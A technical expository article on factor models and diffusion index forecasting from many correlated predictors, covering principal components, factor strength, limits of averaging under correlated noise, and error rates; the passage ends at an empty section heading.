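# Factor models for forecasting from many correlated predictors: factor strength and the limits of diversification

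## Forecasting one series from many correlated ones

A factor model attributes the shared movement of many variables to a few unobserved variables, called common factors, and treats what remains in each variable as noise. Forecasters use factor models when they have many possible predictors of one quantity but only a short record from which to learn how the predictors relate to it. Much of the work comes from macroeconomics, where statistical agencies publish hundreds of monthly series on production, employment, prices and interest rates, and a few decades of data count as a long history. The main practical question is whether adding predictors improves the forecast. The answer depends on how strongly the common factors affect the added predictors and on how correlated the remaining noise is across predictors.

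Stock and Watson (2002) studied a typical case in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*. Their target was the growth of US industrial production over the next twelve months, and their predictors were 149 monthly series starting in January 1959. A table of N predictors over T periods is called a panel. They dated their first forecast January 1970, when twelve-month outcomes were known only for periods starting in January 1969 or earlier. That left 121 months to learn from, so N was already larger than T.

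### Regression on every predictor

The obvious method is ordinary least squares: give each predictor a coefficient, and choose the coefficients that make the squared errors over the past as small as possible. The trouble is that every coefficient also fits a little of the past noise, and that noise will not recur. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, restate a known result on what this costs when N and T are both large and N is smaller than T. If the unpredictable part of the target has variance σ², then having to estimate the coefficients adds

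σ² × N / (T − N)

to the mean squared forecast error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. With 149 predictors and 1,490 months of data (about 124 years) the addition is a ninth of σ². With 298 months it equals σ², which doubles the error that even a perfect forecaster would make. With 160 months it is more than thirteen times σ², and as T falls towards N it grows without limit. The result assumes independent observations, and successive months are not independent, so these figures are a guide to the shape of the problem more than to its exact size.

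Correlation among the predictors does not appear in this formula. Carrasco and Rossi (2016), in *In-sample inference and forecasting in misspecified factor models*, list it as a separate drawback of least squares because high correlation makes a key step of the calculation, inverting a matrix, very imprecise. These points are compatible because correlated predictors make the individual coefficients erratic, but the errors in the coefficients offset each other in the forecast as long as the predictors keep moving together as they did in the past.

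Once N exceeds T, the regression has no unique solution. In January 1970 it would have had 121 equations for 149 unknown coefficients. The sets of coefficients that fit the past perfectly, noise included, form a 28-dimensional space and give different forecasts for the coming year. With real panels, forecasts become inaccurate well before N exceeds T. In *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, Stock and Watson (2004) regressed on all 131 predictors, and the squared errors were often two or even three times those of a simple benchmark.

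A forecaster who keeps only a few predictors has to decide which ones. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, give the example of inflation, which economists commonly predict from the level of real economic activity. Unemployment, capacity utilization and the gap between actual and potential output all measure that activity, and it is hard to say which does so best. Stock and Watson instead pool all the candidates, so that the peculiarities of each series average out and the activity they all measure remains.

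### The two equations

A factor model makes this idea exact. In the notation of Boot and Keijsers (2025), in *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, it consists of one equation for the predictors and one for the target:

x_t = Λ f_t + e_t

y_{t+h} = γ′ f_t + ε_{t+h}

In the first equation, x_t is the list of all N predictor values in month t, and f_t is the much shorter list of the r common factor values in that month. Λ is a table of loadings with N rows and r columns, and each loading measures how strongly one predictor responds to one factor. The idiosyncratic noise, e_t, is the part of each predictor that the factors do not explain.

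In the second equation, y_{t+h} is the target h months later. The list γ contains one coefficient per factor, and γ′f_t is the sum of the factors, each multiplied by its coefficient. The term ε_{t+h} is the part of the target that can't be forecast from the factors, even when they are observed directly. So γ′f_t is the best forecast the factors allow, and the methods are designed to approximate it. Many applications add recent values of the target to this equation.

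The gain is in the count of coefficients. With three factors the second equation has three of them to estimate, where the full regression had 149. The price is an assumption, namely that a predictor tells us about the target only by way of the factors. Stock and Watson (2006), in *Forecasting and Now-Casting with Disparate Predictors*, tested a close relative of it on 132 monthly US series. For every pair of series, they tested whether past values of one help to predict the other when the equation already contains last month's factors. That comes to 103,752 restrictions. More of them failed than chance would produce, but in nearly all of these failures the extra series explained very little. Strictly speaking, then, the assumption is false, though not badly so in that panel. (The test takes one extra series at a time, and so it could miss many small contributions that add up.)

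The main issue in developing these models was how much correlation to allow in the noise. Classical factor analysis, as Anderson and Rubin studied it in 1956, requires noise that is independent across variables and normally distributed. In 1977 Sargent and Sims, and separately Geweke, applied the idea to economic time series, usually with a small number of series. Independence is hard to defend for economic data, because two measures of the money supply, for instance, will share movements unrelated to the wider economy. In 1983 Chamberlain and Rothschild, who were studying asset prices, proposed the approximate factor model, which allows correlated noise as long as the correlation stays local.

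Each series has a sum of absolute covariances between its noise and the noise of every series in the panel. Correlation in the noise is "local" if the average of these sums over all series stays below a fixed bound as the panel grows, which Stock and Watson require. The condition holds in a panel of any size if the noise in each series overlaps with that of five neighbours. If the noise in each series has a correlation of just 0.1 with the noise in all the others, the sums grow with N and the condition fails. Under this and some further conditions, Stock and Watson proved that a forecast from estimated factors approaches the forecast from the true ones as N and T both grow. The rate of convergence depends on the strength of the factors.

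### Principal components in a panel of four series

Nobody observes the factors, so the forecaster has to estimate them, and the usual estimates are principal components. A panel of four invented series is enough to show what these are. Suppose that factory output, employment and hours worked have correlations of 0.6 with one another, and that the gold price has no correlation with any of them. Rescale each series to have mean zero and variance one. The covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each series on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere, is then:

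| | Output | Employment | Hours | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Employment | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hours | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Gold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four series that has the largest variance when the squares of the weights must add up to one. It puts a weight of about 0.58 on each of the first three series and none on gold. Its variance, 2.2, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first. Here it is the gold price, with eigenvalue 1. The other two components are contrasts among the first three series, such as output minus employment, with eigenvalues of 0.4 each. The eigenvalues add up to 4, the total variance in the panel, so the first component captures 55% of it.

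A factor model with a single factor produces exactly this matrix. Output, employment and hours each have a loading of √0.6 (about 0.77) and a noise variance of 0.4, while gold has a loading of zero, so it is all noise. The squared loadings sum to 1.8, and adding the noise variance of 0.4 gives the top eigenvalue, 2.2.

The gold price ranks second among the components although no other series shares its movements, so a high rank does not show that a component is a common factor. With four series, an eigenvalue of 2.2 does not stand out much from an eigenvalue of 1. If the panel contained a hundred series like the first three, the top eigenvalue would be 60.4 and every other eigenvalue would still be 1 or less. Bai and Ng (2023), in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, take this widening gap as the defining characteristic of an approximate factor model: the factors' eigenvalues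 grow without limit as N grows, while those of the noise stay bounded.

Principal components also have a least-squares interpretation, which shows why both dimensions of the panel matter. A forecaster who knew the loadings could estimate each month's factors by a regression across the N series, and one who knew the factors could estimate each series' loadings by a regression across the T months. In practice the forecaster knows neither, so principal components estimate both at once by choosing the factors and loadings that minimize the sum of squared residuals over all N × T entries of the panel. The factor estimates are therefore less precise when N is small, and the loading estimates are less precise when T is small.

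### The diffusion index forecast

A forecast from a regression on estimated factors is called a diffusion index forecast. The name comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research, whose business-cycle analysts had long used "diffusion indexes", such as the share of industries with rising employment, to measure common movement across many series. Stock and Watson made their forecast of January 1970 as follows.

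1. Transform and standardize the predictors. Most economic series trend upwards, so the forecaster replaces them with growth rates or changes, then rescales each one to mean zero and variance one. Without the rescaling, a series could dominate the components merely because of its units.
2. Extract the principal components from all 133 months of predictors, January 1959 to January 1970. When N exceeds T this causes no difficulty, because a T × T matrix yields equivalent components.
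3. Choose how many components to keep. Stock and Watson allowed up to ten and compared several information criteria, which are formulas that reward fit and charge a penalty for each additional component. Some of these measure fit to the panel and others measure fit to the target.
4. Regress the target on the chosen components over the 121 months with known outcomes. The last twelve months of predictors help to estimate the factors but cannot enter this regression.
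5. Multiply the January 1970 values of the components by the estimated coefficients and add up. The sum is the forecast of growth to January 1971.

They then repeated the whole procedure, including standardization, for each following month until December 1997. They never used data from after the forecast date, but the figures were later revisions of those a forecaster would have seen at the time.

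In their 2006 lecture, Stock and Watson named seven factors estimated from the 132 US series. They associated the first with real activity (by their estimate, it accounted for 93% of the variation in industrial production), the second and third with price inflation, and the fourth with long-term interest rates. Such names need some caution, because the data determine the factors only up to a rotation. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the loadings ΛR with the factors R⁻¹f_t give the same predictors as Λ with f_t, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions. Software chooses one version by convention, typically by making the estimated factors uncorrelated and ordering them by the variance they explain.

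Estimation may mix the true factors, but this does not affect the forecast if the forecaster keeps all the factors, because regressing the target on them undoes the mixing. Suppose the true factors are activity, with a value of 2 this month, and prices, with a value of 1, and their coefficients in the target equation are 0.5 and −0.3. The forecast is 0.7. If the estimation procedure instead produces the sum of the two factors, 3, and their difference, 1, a regression of the target on these gives coefficients of 0.1 and 0.4, and the forecast is again 0.7. A forecaster who keeps only the first of two components is relying on the direction of greatest variance among the predictors, and the target may depend on the other one.

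### Factor strength

In the four-series example, the factor stood out once a hundred series responded to it, but a larger panel may not contain that many. Suppose that every series that responds to a factor has a squared loading of 0.6. If the factor moves all N series in the panel, the sum of squared loadings is 0.6N. If it moves only about √N of them, say because each new batch of predictors contains fewer relevant ones than the last, the sum is about 0.6√N. If it moves only the same ten series however many predictors the forecaster adds, the sum stays at 6.

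| Series that respond | Sum at N = 100 | Sum at N = 400 | Sum at N = 10,000 | α | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All N | 60 | 240 | 6,000 | 1 | Strong factor |
| About √N | 6 | 12 | 60 | ½ | Weaker factor |
| Ten | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Factor of bounded strength |

A factor has strength α if its sum of squared loadings grows in proportion to N^α, where N is the number of series. Bai and Ng require Λ′Λ/N^α, where Λ is the matrix of loadings, to converge to a positive definite matrix as N grows. With a single factor, Λ′Λ is the sum of squared loadings, so the ratio must converge to a positive number. A strong factor has α = 1. It need not move every series, since moving a fixed share of them, such as half, gives the same rate of growth. A weaker factor has α between 0 and 1, and its sum of squared loadings grows more slowly than N. If α = 0, the sum stays bounded. Strength depends on the size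 of the loadings as well as the number of series that respond, so a factor that moves every series, but with loadings that shrink as N grows, can have the same α as one that moves only a few series strongly.

The second and third rows of the table are identical at N = 100. α describes how a panel would behave if it kept growing, but a forecaster has one panel of one size. If ten of a hundred series respond, the count is equally consistent with α = ½ (ten is the square root of a hundred) and with a factor that will never affect more than ten series. *Simpler Proofs for Approximate Factor Models of Large Dimensions* (2020), an earlier version of Bai and Ng's article, accordingly bases the choice between strong and weak factors on the researcher's objective and on which assumptions the researcher finds defensible.

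Authors use the word "weak" for different cases. Onatski (2012) calls a factor weak when α = 0. Boot and Keijsers call loadings weak whenever α is below 1, and describe Onatski's setting as weaker still. *Mining the Factor Zoo* (2022) follows Uematsu and Yamagata, who call a factor weak if the number of series it affects grows like N^α with α strictly between 0 and 1. *Identifying and exploiting alpha in linear asset pricing models* (2024) uses the term "semi-strong" factors, and estimates strength from the share of series with statistically significant loadings. Bai and Ng prefer the term "weaker loadings", and keep "weak factors" for factors whose own variation builds up more slowly than the number of periods.

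Principal components fail when factors are weak in Onatski's sense, but not always when they are weak in Boot and Keijsers's sense. Bai and Ng proved that for any α above 0, the estimates remain consistent (their error goes to zero as the data grow without limit), provided that T is large enough relative to N^(1−α).

When α = 0, a factor also cannot be distinguished from correlated idiosyncratic noise using the covariance matrix alone. A factor that moves only ten series produces correlation only among those ten, and the approximate factor model allows the same correlation in the noise. The factor's eigenvalue stays bounded as series are added, as do those of the noise.

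## What averaging over predictors removes and what it leaves

The simplest way to estimate a factor is to average the predictors that respond to it, and the arithmetic of an average is exact in a panel of any size. Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, begin with one factor and equal loadings. Choose the factor's units so that every loading equals one. Predictor i in month t is then f_t + e_it, and the average of N predictors is

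f_t + (e_1t + … + e_Nt) / N

Every predictor contains the same f_t, so averaging leaves the factor intact, and the only question is how far it reduces the noise. Suppose that each noise term has variance σ² and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum is then N variances of σ² plus N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average noise:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

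The part with N in the denominator shrinks as predictors are added, but ρσ² does not. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) derive the same formula for averages of economists' forecasts in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* and show where equal correlation can come from. If each noise term is the sum of a shared component and its own independent part, then ρσ² is the variance of the shared component. Averaging leaves that component intact for the same reason that it leaves f_t intact.

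Adding a predictor to an average of N lowers the noise variance by σ²(1 − ρ)/[N(N + 1)]. Whatever the value of ρ, the eleventh predictor lowers it by only 1.8% as much as the second, and ten predictors remove nine tenths of the noise variance that averaging can remove. Correlation determines how much can be removed. Going from ten predictors to a hundred cuts the remaining noise variance from 0.1σ² to 0.01σ² when ρ = 0, but only from 0.28σ² to 0.208σ² when ρ = 0.2.

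### The effective number of predictors

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, restated this loss as a head count. As Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, explain the derivation, Clemen and Winkler asked how many independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same error variance as a larger group of correlated ones. For predictors, the average of n independent ones has noise variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the formula above and solving for n gives the effective number of predictors:

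n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, n rises towards 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Predictors averaged | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 4.8 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 4.98 | 1.998 |
| Ceiling | 50 | 5 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred predictors are worth fewer than five independent ones. Clemen and Winkler called such upper bounds "remarkably low", and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, still thought the result surprising enough to need an intuitive explanation. The column for ρ = 0.02 deserves as much attention. In 121 months of independent data, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so a forecaster looking at any one pair of predictors would not notice a correlation of 0.02. Yet it costs a panel of a hundred about two thirds of its nominal size. (Negative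 correlations would help, but N series cannot all have pairwise correlations below −1/(N − 1), which is close to zero in a large panel.)

Real panels do not have equal correlations, but Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula still holds on average for any covariance matrix. The noise variance of a k-predictor average, averaged over every possible group of k predictors in the panel, is σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, where σ² is now the mean variance and ρ is the mean covariance divided by the mean variance. The proof is by counting, since every predictor appears in the same number of groups, and so does every pair.

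Individual groups can still differ a great deal. For example, a hundred predictors might fall into ten categories of ten, with noise of variance one and a noise correlation of 0.6 within a category and zero between categories. The mean correlation is then only about 0.055. Ten predictors from a single category have an effective number of 1.6, while ten from ten different categories have an effective number of 10. For ten chosen at random, the effective number is about 6.7, based on the mean variance over all such groups. All hundred together have an effective number of 15.6.

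The forecaster could then enlarge this panel to a thousand predictors in two ways. Adding ninety new categories of ten predictors would raise the effective number to 156. Adding ninety predictors to each of the existing ten categories would raise it only to 16.6, just short of a ceiling of 16.7. Boivin and Ng observe that macroeconomic panels usually draw on a few broad categories, such as industrial production, prices and interest rates, and tend to grow in the second, less useful way, by adding series from the same categories.

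### Duplicated and noisy predictors

Perfectly correlated noise is the extreme case. Boivin and Ng consider a researcher who unintentionally includes each of N₁ series twice. The panel has 2N₁ columns, but the noise variance of the average is still σ²/N₁.

Duplicating only some of the series makes the average noisier. If ten series have independent noise with variance one, their average has a noise variance of 0.1. If ten copies of one series are then added, that series has eleven twentieths of the weight, the other nine have one twentieth each, and the noise variance of the average rises to (11² + 9)/20² = 0.325. The panel has doubled in size, but its effective number of series has fallen from ten to about three. Exact copies are rare, but a panel that contains an industry total and many of its overlapping sub-totals comes close.

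Predictors can also do harm when their noise is independent, if there is too much of it. Suppose that N₁ good predictors have noise variance σ₁² and the forecaster adds N₂ noisier ones with variance σ₂², all independent. The equal-weighted average over everything is worse than the average over the good ones alone when

(N₁σ₁² + N₂σ₂²) / (N₁ + N₂)² > σ₁² / N₁

Boivin and Ng give the condition in this form. Multiplying out and cancelling N₁²σ₁² from both sides leaves N₁N₂σ₂² > (2N₁N₂ + N₂²)σ₁², or

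σ₂² / σ₁² > 2 + N₂/N₁

With twenty good predictors and twenty noisy ones, adding the noisy ones to the average reduces its noise variance only if their own noise variance is less than 3 times that of the good ones. If σ₁² = 1, averaging the good predictors alone gives a noise variance of 1/20 = 0.05. Adding noisy predictors with a variance of 3 gives (20 + 60)/1,600, the same 0.05. The result falls to 0.0375 if their variance is 2 and rises to 0.0625 if it is 4.

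The threshold rises with N₂. Adding twenty predictors with a noise variance of 4 raises the variance of the average, adding forty leaves it unchanged, and adding a hundred lowers it to 0.029. With enough predictors, independent noise averages out however large it is, but correlated noise does not. If the noise in the hundred noisy predictors has a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the variance of the overall average is 0.58, more than eleven times the variance from averaging the good predictors alone.

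### Fixed, optimal and estimated weights

All of this harm comes from the equal weights. A forecaster who knew the covariance matrix of the noise, Ω, could choose the weights that minimize the variance of the average noise subject to adding up to one. Diebold and colleagues give the solution, which goes back to Bates and Granger in 1969:

w = Ω⁻¹1 / (1′Ω⁻¹1)

where 1 stands for a column of ones. With these weights an added predictor can never increase the noise variance, because the forecaster always has the option of giving it a weight of zero and keeping the old average. The table shows the noise variance when noisy predictors of variance 4 join the twenty good ones.

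| Noisy predictors added | Equal weights, independent noise | Equal weights, correlation 0.2 | Optimal weights, independent noise | Optimal weights, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.147 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 0.063 | 0.253 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.397 | 0.033 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.579 | 0.022 | 0.047 |

Optimal weights keep new predictors from making the average worse, but they can't add information that the predictors lack. When the new predictors' noise is correlated, a hundred of them are hardly better than ten. When all variances and correlations in the panel are equal, equal weights are optimal, so the ceiling of 1/ρ applies to every weighted average.

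Principal components fall between the two kinds of weights. They depend on the data, but Boivin and Ng point out that they agree with the maximum likelihood weights of classical factor analysis only if the noise terms have equal variances and are uncorrelated. How much this matters depends on whether the noise is correlated. Suppose the factor has a variance of one, the predictors are standardized and their covariance matrix is known exactly. With twenty independent noisy predictors added, the first component, rescaled to the units of the factor, has a noise variance of 0.042, close to the optimal 0.040 because standardizing has already reduced the weight of the noisy series. With a hundred correlated ones added, its noise variance is about 0.49, because the first component captures shared variation whether it comes from the factor or from the noise.

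In practice the forecaster has to estimate Ω, and small errors in it can make the weighted average noisier than a single predictor. Take two predictors whose noise has variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8. The optimal weights are 4/3 and −1/3. The second weight is negative because the second predictor is more useful for subtracting the noise it shares with the first than for measuring the factor. These weights reduce the noise variance from 1, using the first predictor alone, to 0.8. If the true correlation is 0.5, the same weights raise the variance to 1.33, and the forecaster would do better to ignore the second predictor. A panel of 149 predictors has 11,175 distinct variances and covariances. With only 133 months of data, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so the forecaster cannot use the formula without further assumptions.

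Researchers who combined forecasts met this problem early. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of two decades of this work, reports that weighted averages based on estimated correlations performed poorly in Newbold and Granger's 1974 comparison. Winkler and Makridakis (1983) also concluded that it is usually better to ignore correlations when calculating the weights. Their result concerns forecasts rather than raw predictors, but the algebra of the weights is identical.

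### Shared signal and shared error

So far we have treated the factor as the quantity to estimate and correlation in the noise as a nuisance. A forecaster cannot always distinguish the two using the predictors alone. For example, two large panels might both have predictors with variance one and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair.

In panel A, one factor accounts for 0.6 of each predictor's variance and independent noise for the other 0.4. The predictors might be sales volumes in many industries, all responding to real activity. In panel B, the predictors are the money value of sales in the same industries. Real activity accounts for 0.3 of each predictor's variance, inflation for another 0.3 and independent noise for 0.4. For simplicity, we assume that inflation and real activity are uncorrelated. The two panels have identical covariance matrices and principal components. The table gives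 the squared correlation between the average of the predictors and real activity.

| Predictors averaged | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.50 |

For a target that depends on real activity, inflation in panel B is an error common to all the predictors, so averaging cannot remove it. If the target is instead the growth of total spending in money terms, which depends equally on activity and inflation, panel B does as well as panel A did. The benefit of adding more predictors therefore depends on whether the source of their correlation also drives the target, and high correlation alone is no reason to expect little benefit.

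The effective number is easy to misapply because two versions of it are in use. In the version used above, ρ is the correlation between the noise terms. In panel A that correlation is zero, so the effective number has no ceiling. In panel B, with inflation counted as noise, it is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the ceiling is 2.3. Hogarth published a formula in 1978 that uses the correlation between the experts' opinions instead. Broomell and Budescu show that it has the same algebraic form, but it measures the factor by which averaging raises the squared correlation with the target. The correlation between predictors is 0.6 in both panels, so averaging multiplies the squared correlation with the target by at most 1/0.6, or 1.67, raising it from 0.6 to 1 in panel A and from 0.3 to 0.5 in panel B. A forecaster who put 0.6 into the formula and concluded that a hundred sales series are worth fewer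 than two independent measurements of activity would be badly wrong about panel A.

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the predictors share, but a regression can sometimes subtract it. If panel B also contained an accurate price index, a regression on average sales and that index could subtract the inflation, and the squared correlation with activity would rise from 0.50 to nearly 1. Adding one predictor that mixes activity and inflation in different proportions would help more than adding any number of sales series. If every predictor contains the two in the same proportions, though, no weighting can separate them.

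### The condition on a growing panel

In general, equal-weight averaging removes the noise if the largest eigenvalue of Ω stays below a fixed bound as the panel grows. For any set of weights, the variance of the weighted noise is at most this eigenvalue multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights that sum is 1/N, so the variance goes to zero as N increases.

With equal correlations, the largest eigenvalue is σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ], which grows linearly with N. Dividing it by N gives the variance of the average, including the part that does not shrink as N grows. In the panel of categories, the largest eigenvalue is 6.4 for any number of categories if each has ten members, but it grows without limit if the number of members per category keeps growing. Boivin and Ng note that the condition can be checked conveniently because the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the largest row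 sum of absolute covariances.

*Arbitrage, Factor Structure, and Mean-Variance Analysis on Large Asset Markets* (Chamberlain and Rothschild, 1983) placed this condition on the noise in asset returns. A portfolio is a weighted average of returns, and it is well diversified if it is spread so thinly that the sum of squared weights goes to zero. A companion article, *Funds, Factors, and Diversification in Arbitrage Pricing Models* (Chamberlain, 1983), states that "a well-diversified portfolio contains only factor variance." The investor cannot remove this remaining variance by diversifying, and a forecaster does the same averaging in order to keep it.

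An equal-weighted average can remove a shared error even when the largest eigenvalue is unbounded. Suppose a shared error affects only about √N of the predictors. The largest eigenvalue then grows roughly like √N, but an equal-weighted average over all N predictors still removes the error because √N/N goes to zero. An average over just those √N predictors is also well diversified in Chamberlain's sense, yet it keeps the shared error in full. Only a bounded eigenvalue ensures that every diversified set of weights removes such errors, including weights that the forecaster has estimated from the data.

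## Theory: how fast the error falls with strong and with weaker factors

An average with fixed weights has one source of error, the noise that survives the averaging. A diffusion index forecast has two more, because the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients of the target equation and because the target contains a shock that no predictor reveals in advance. Bai and Ng (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, work out how the three combine. Let month T be the latest one, f̃_T its estimated factors and γ̂ the estimated coefficients. Adding and subtracting γ′f̃_T splits the forecast error exactly:

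y_{T+h} − γ̂′f̃_T = ε_{T+h} − (γ̂ − γ)′f̃_T − γ′(f̃_T − f_T)

(The notation leaves out the rotation of the estimated factors, which the regression undoes.) The shock ε_{T+h} has variance σ_ε² whatever the forecaster does. The error in the coefficients, γ̂ − γ, comes from past shocks to the target, and its variance shrinks like 1/T. The error in the factors, f̃_T − f_T, comes from the noise in the N predictors in month T. If the factors are strong, its variance shrinks like 1/N. In a large panel these errors are nearly independent of one another, so their variances add up:

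mean squared forecast error ≈ σ_ε² + a/T + b/N

For a single factor with variance one, loadings of one and independent noise of variance σ_e², the constants are a = σ_ε² and b = γ²σ_e². With r uncorrelated factors, a is about rσ_ε². Three factors and 298 months of data therefore add about 1% to σ_ε², whereas least squares on 149 predictors would double it. In an ordinary regression each new predictor reduces precision, but here, as Bai and Ng point out, new predictors improve it because they are used only to measure the factors.

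The table takes T = 200 and sets γ and both variances to one.

| Predictors | Shock | Coefficients | Factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 1.105 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 1.015 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 1.006 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 1.005 |

Going from 10 predictors to 100 lowers the total by 8%, and going from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by less than 1%. The gains flatten partly because b/N falls ever more slowly and partly because it is soon tiny next to the two parts that N does not affect. The value of a larger panel therefore depends on how predictable the target is. If the shock had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, going from 10 predictors to 100 would cut the total by 45%.

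### Strong factors

The 1/N in this formula needs a proof, because the forecaster knows neither the factors nor the loadings. Stock and Watson start from the two regressions that principal components combine. With known loadings, the regression across the N predictors would estimate the factors of month t with error

(Λ′Λ/N)⁻¹ × (λ_1e_1t + … + λ_Ne_Nt)/N

For strong factors, Λ′Λ/N converges to a fixed invertible matrix as N grows. In the error, its inverse multiplies a weighted average of the noise. Since the noise is correlated only locally, the variance of this average shrinks like 1/N, and the error shrinks like 1/√N. If the factors were known, the regression over the T months would estimate the loadings with an error that shrinks like 1/√T.

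When the factors and loadings are both unknown, the proof uses the matrix X′X/(NT), where X is the T × N table of data. Its leading eigenvectors give the estimated loadings. The eigenvalues due to strong factors stay away from zero as the panel grows, while the largest eigenvalue due to noise is of order 1/min(N, T) under the conditions Bai and Ng state in their 2023 article. Once the gap between the two is wide enough, the noise barely changes the leading eigenvectors from those the factors alone would produce.

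Stock and Watson's consistency proof relies on this gap and holds whatever the relative growth rates of N and T. It also allows the loadings to drift, provided that each loading moves by an amount of order 1/T a month, which accumulates to about 1/√T over the whole sample, and that the movements are not shared by a large part of the panel. A change that affects many predictors at once would act like a new factor.

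Bai and Ng showed in 2002 that the squared error of the estimated factors, averaged over all months, is at most of order 1/N + 1/T. The error itself is therefore at most of order 1/√N or 1/√T, whichever is larger, which means it shrinks at the rate min(√N, √T). Bai (2003), in *Inferential Theory for Factor Models of Large Dimensions*, derived the distribution of the errors. In a single month, the error of the estimated factors is approximately normal with a variance of order 1/N, provided that √N/T goes to zero. The common component of a predictor, λ_i′f_t, combines an estimated loading with an estimated factor, so its estimate converges at the rate min(√N, √T). So does the estimate of γ′f_T, the predictable part of the target, as Bai and Ng showed in 2006. Halving the error in the predictable part takes four times as many predictors and four times as many months.

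Neither the number of predictors (N) nor the number of months (T) can fully replace the other. Bai notes that with N fixed, even unlimited months of data would reveal the loadings but not the factors, because a given month's factors affect only that month's N observations. With T fixed and N growing, the factor estimates are consistent only if the noise has, on average across predictors, the same variance in every month and no correlation between months. That restriction is not needed when both N and T grow.

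### Treating estimated factors as known

Software that regresses the target on estimated factors usually reports standard errors as though the factors had been observed. Bai and Ng (2006) proved that this is valid for the coefficients if √T/N goes to zero. Suppose, for example, that the factor is estimated by the average of N predictors with loadings of one. This average equals f_t plus noise of variance 1/N, and the noise makes the estimated coefficient converge to γN/(N + 1) instead of γ. With γ = 1 and N = 100, the shortfall is about 0.01. It hardly matters with 200 months of data, because the coefficient's standard error is about 0.07. With 10,000 months, √T/N would equal one and the standard error would be 0.01, as large as the shortfall.

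The general proof uses the same comparison. The regressors are correlated with their own estimation error, and the sample average of the product of the two is of order 1/min(N, T). Past shocks to the target cause an error of order 1/√T in the coefficients. The ratio of the first quantity to the second goes to zero when √T/N does.

The requirement is stricter for the predictable part of the target, γ′f_T. The coefficient estimates average the factor errors over all T months, but the forecast uses the factors of a single month, and their error of order 1/√N does not average out. This error is negligible relative to the coefficient error only if T/N goes to zero. In Stock and Watson's panel of January 1970, with 149 predictors and 121 months, √T/N was 0.07 and T/N was 0.81. By this rough measure, a researcher could have trusted the usual standard errors of the coefficients, but a confidence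 interval for expected growth would have been too narrow unless it allowed for the factor error.

An interval for the outcome itself is less sensitive because most of its width comes from the variance of the shock, but leaving out the other two parts still understates the uncertainty in any finite panel.

### Weaker factors

All of this assumes α = 1. When the sum of squared loadings grows only like N^α, Bai and Ng showed in 2023 that the average squared error of the estimated factors is at most of order

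N^(−α) + (N^(1−α)/T)²

The error here is the squared distance between the estimated factors and a rotation of the true ones, averaged over the T months. We call N^(−α) the averaging term and (N^(1−α)/T)² the loading term, after their sources.

The averaging term remains even if the forecaster knows the loadings. With one factor and independent noise of variance σ², the regression across predictors estimates f_t with error variance σ² divided by the sum of squared loadings. That sum grows like N^α, so the variance falls like N^(−α). With 400 predictors and all constants set to one, the variance is 1/400 if the factor is strong (α = 1) and 1/20 if α = ½. Predictors that do not respond to the factor have zero loadings and receive no weight, so they do not affect the estimate.

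The loading term appears because the forecaster estimates the loadings from the same data. Suppose for a moment that the factor is known and has variance one. The estimated loading of predictor i is then roughly the average of f_s × x_is over all months s, which equals

λ_i + (f_1e_i1 + … + f_Te_iT)/T

This sum includes f_te_it/T, which comes from the predictor's noise in month t. To estimate the factor in month t, the forecaster multiplies each x_it by its estimated loading and adds up the results over the predictors. The noise e_it in x_it is then multiplied by f_te_it/T, which gives f_te_it²/T. Because e_it² is never negative, these products do not cancel across the N predictors, and they add up to about Nσ²f_t/T. Dividing by the sum of squared loadings leaves an error of order N^(1−α)/T, whose square is the loading term. Every predictor adds to this error, including those that contain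 no information about the factor.

The harm from this extra amount depends on the noise. If the noise has the same variance in every month and is uncorrelated between months, the extra amount is proportional to f_t and only changes the units of the estimated factor. If the noise persists from month to month, e_it is also correlated with the noise in neighbouring months, so the estimate for month t includes part of the factor values from those months, which a change of units cannot correct. The bound covers both cases.

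For strong factors the bound becomes 1/N + 1/T², which is tighter than the 1/N + 1/T that Bai and Ng proved in 2002 for the same error. With N = 10,000 predictors, T = 200 months and all constants equal to one, the old bound is 0.0051 and the new one is 0.000125.

### An example with 200 months

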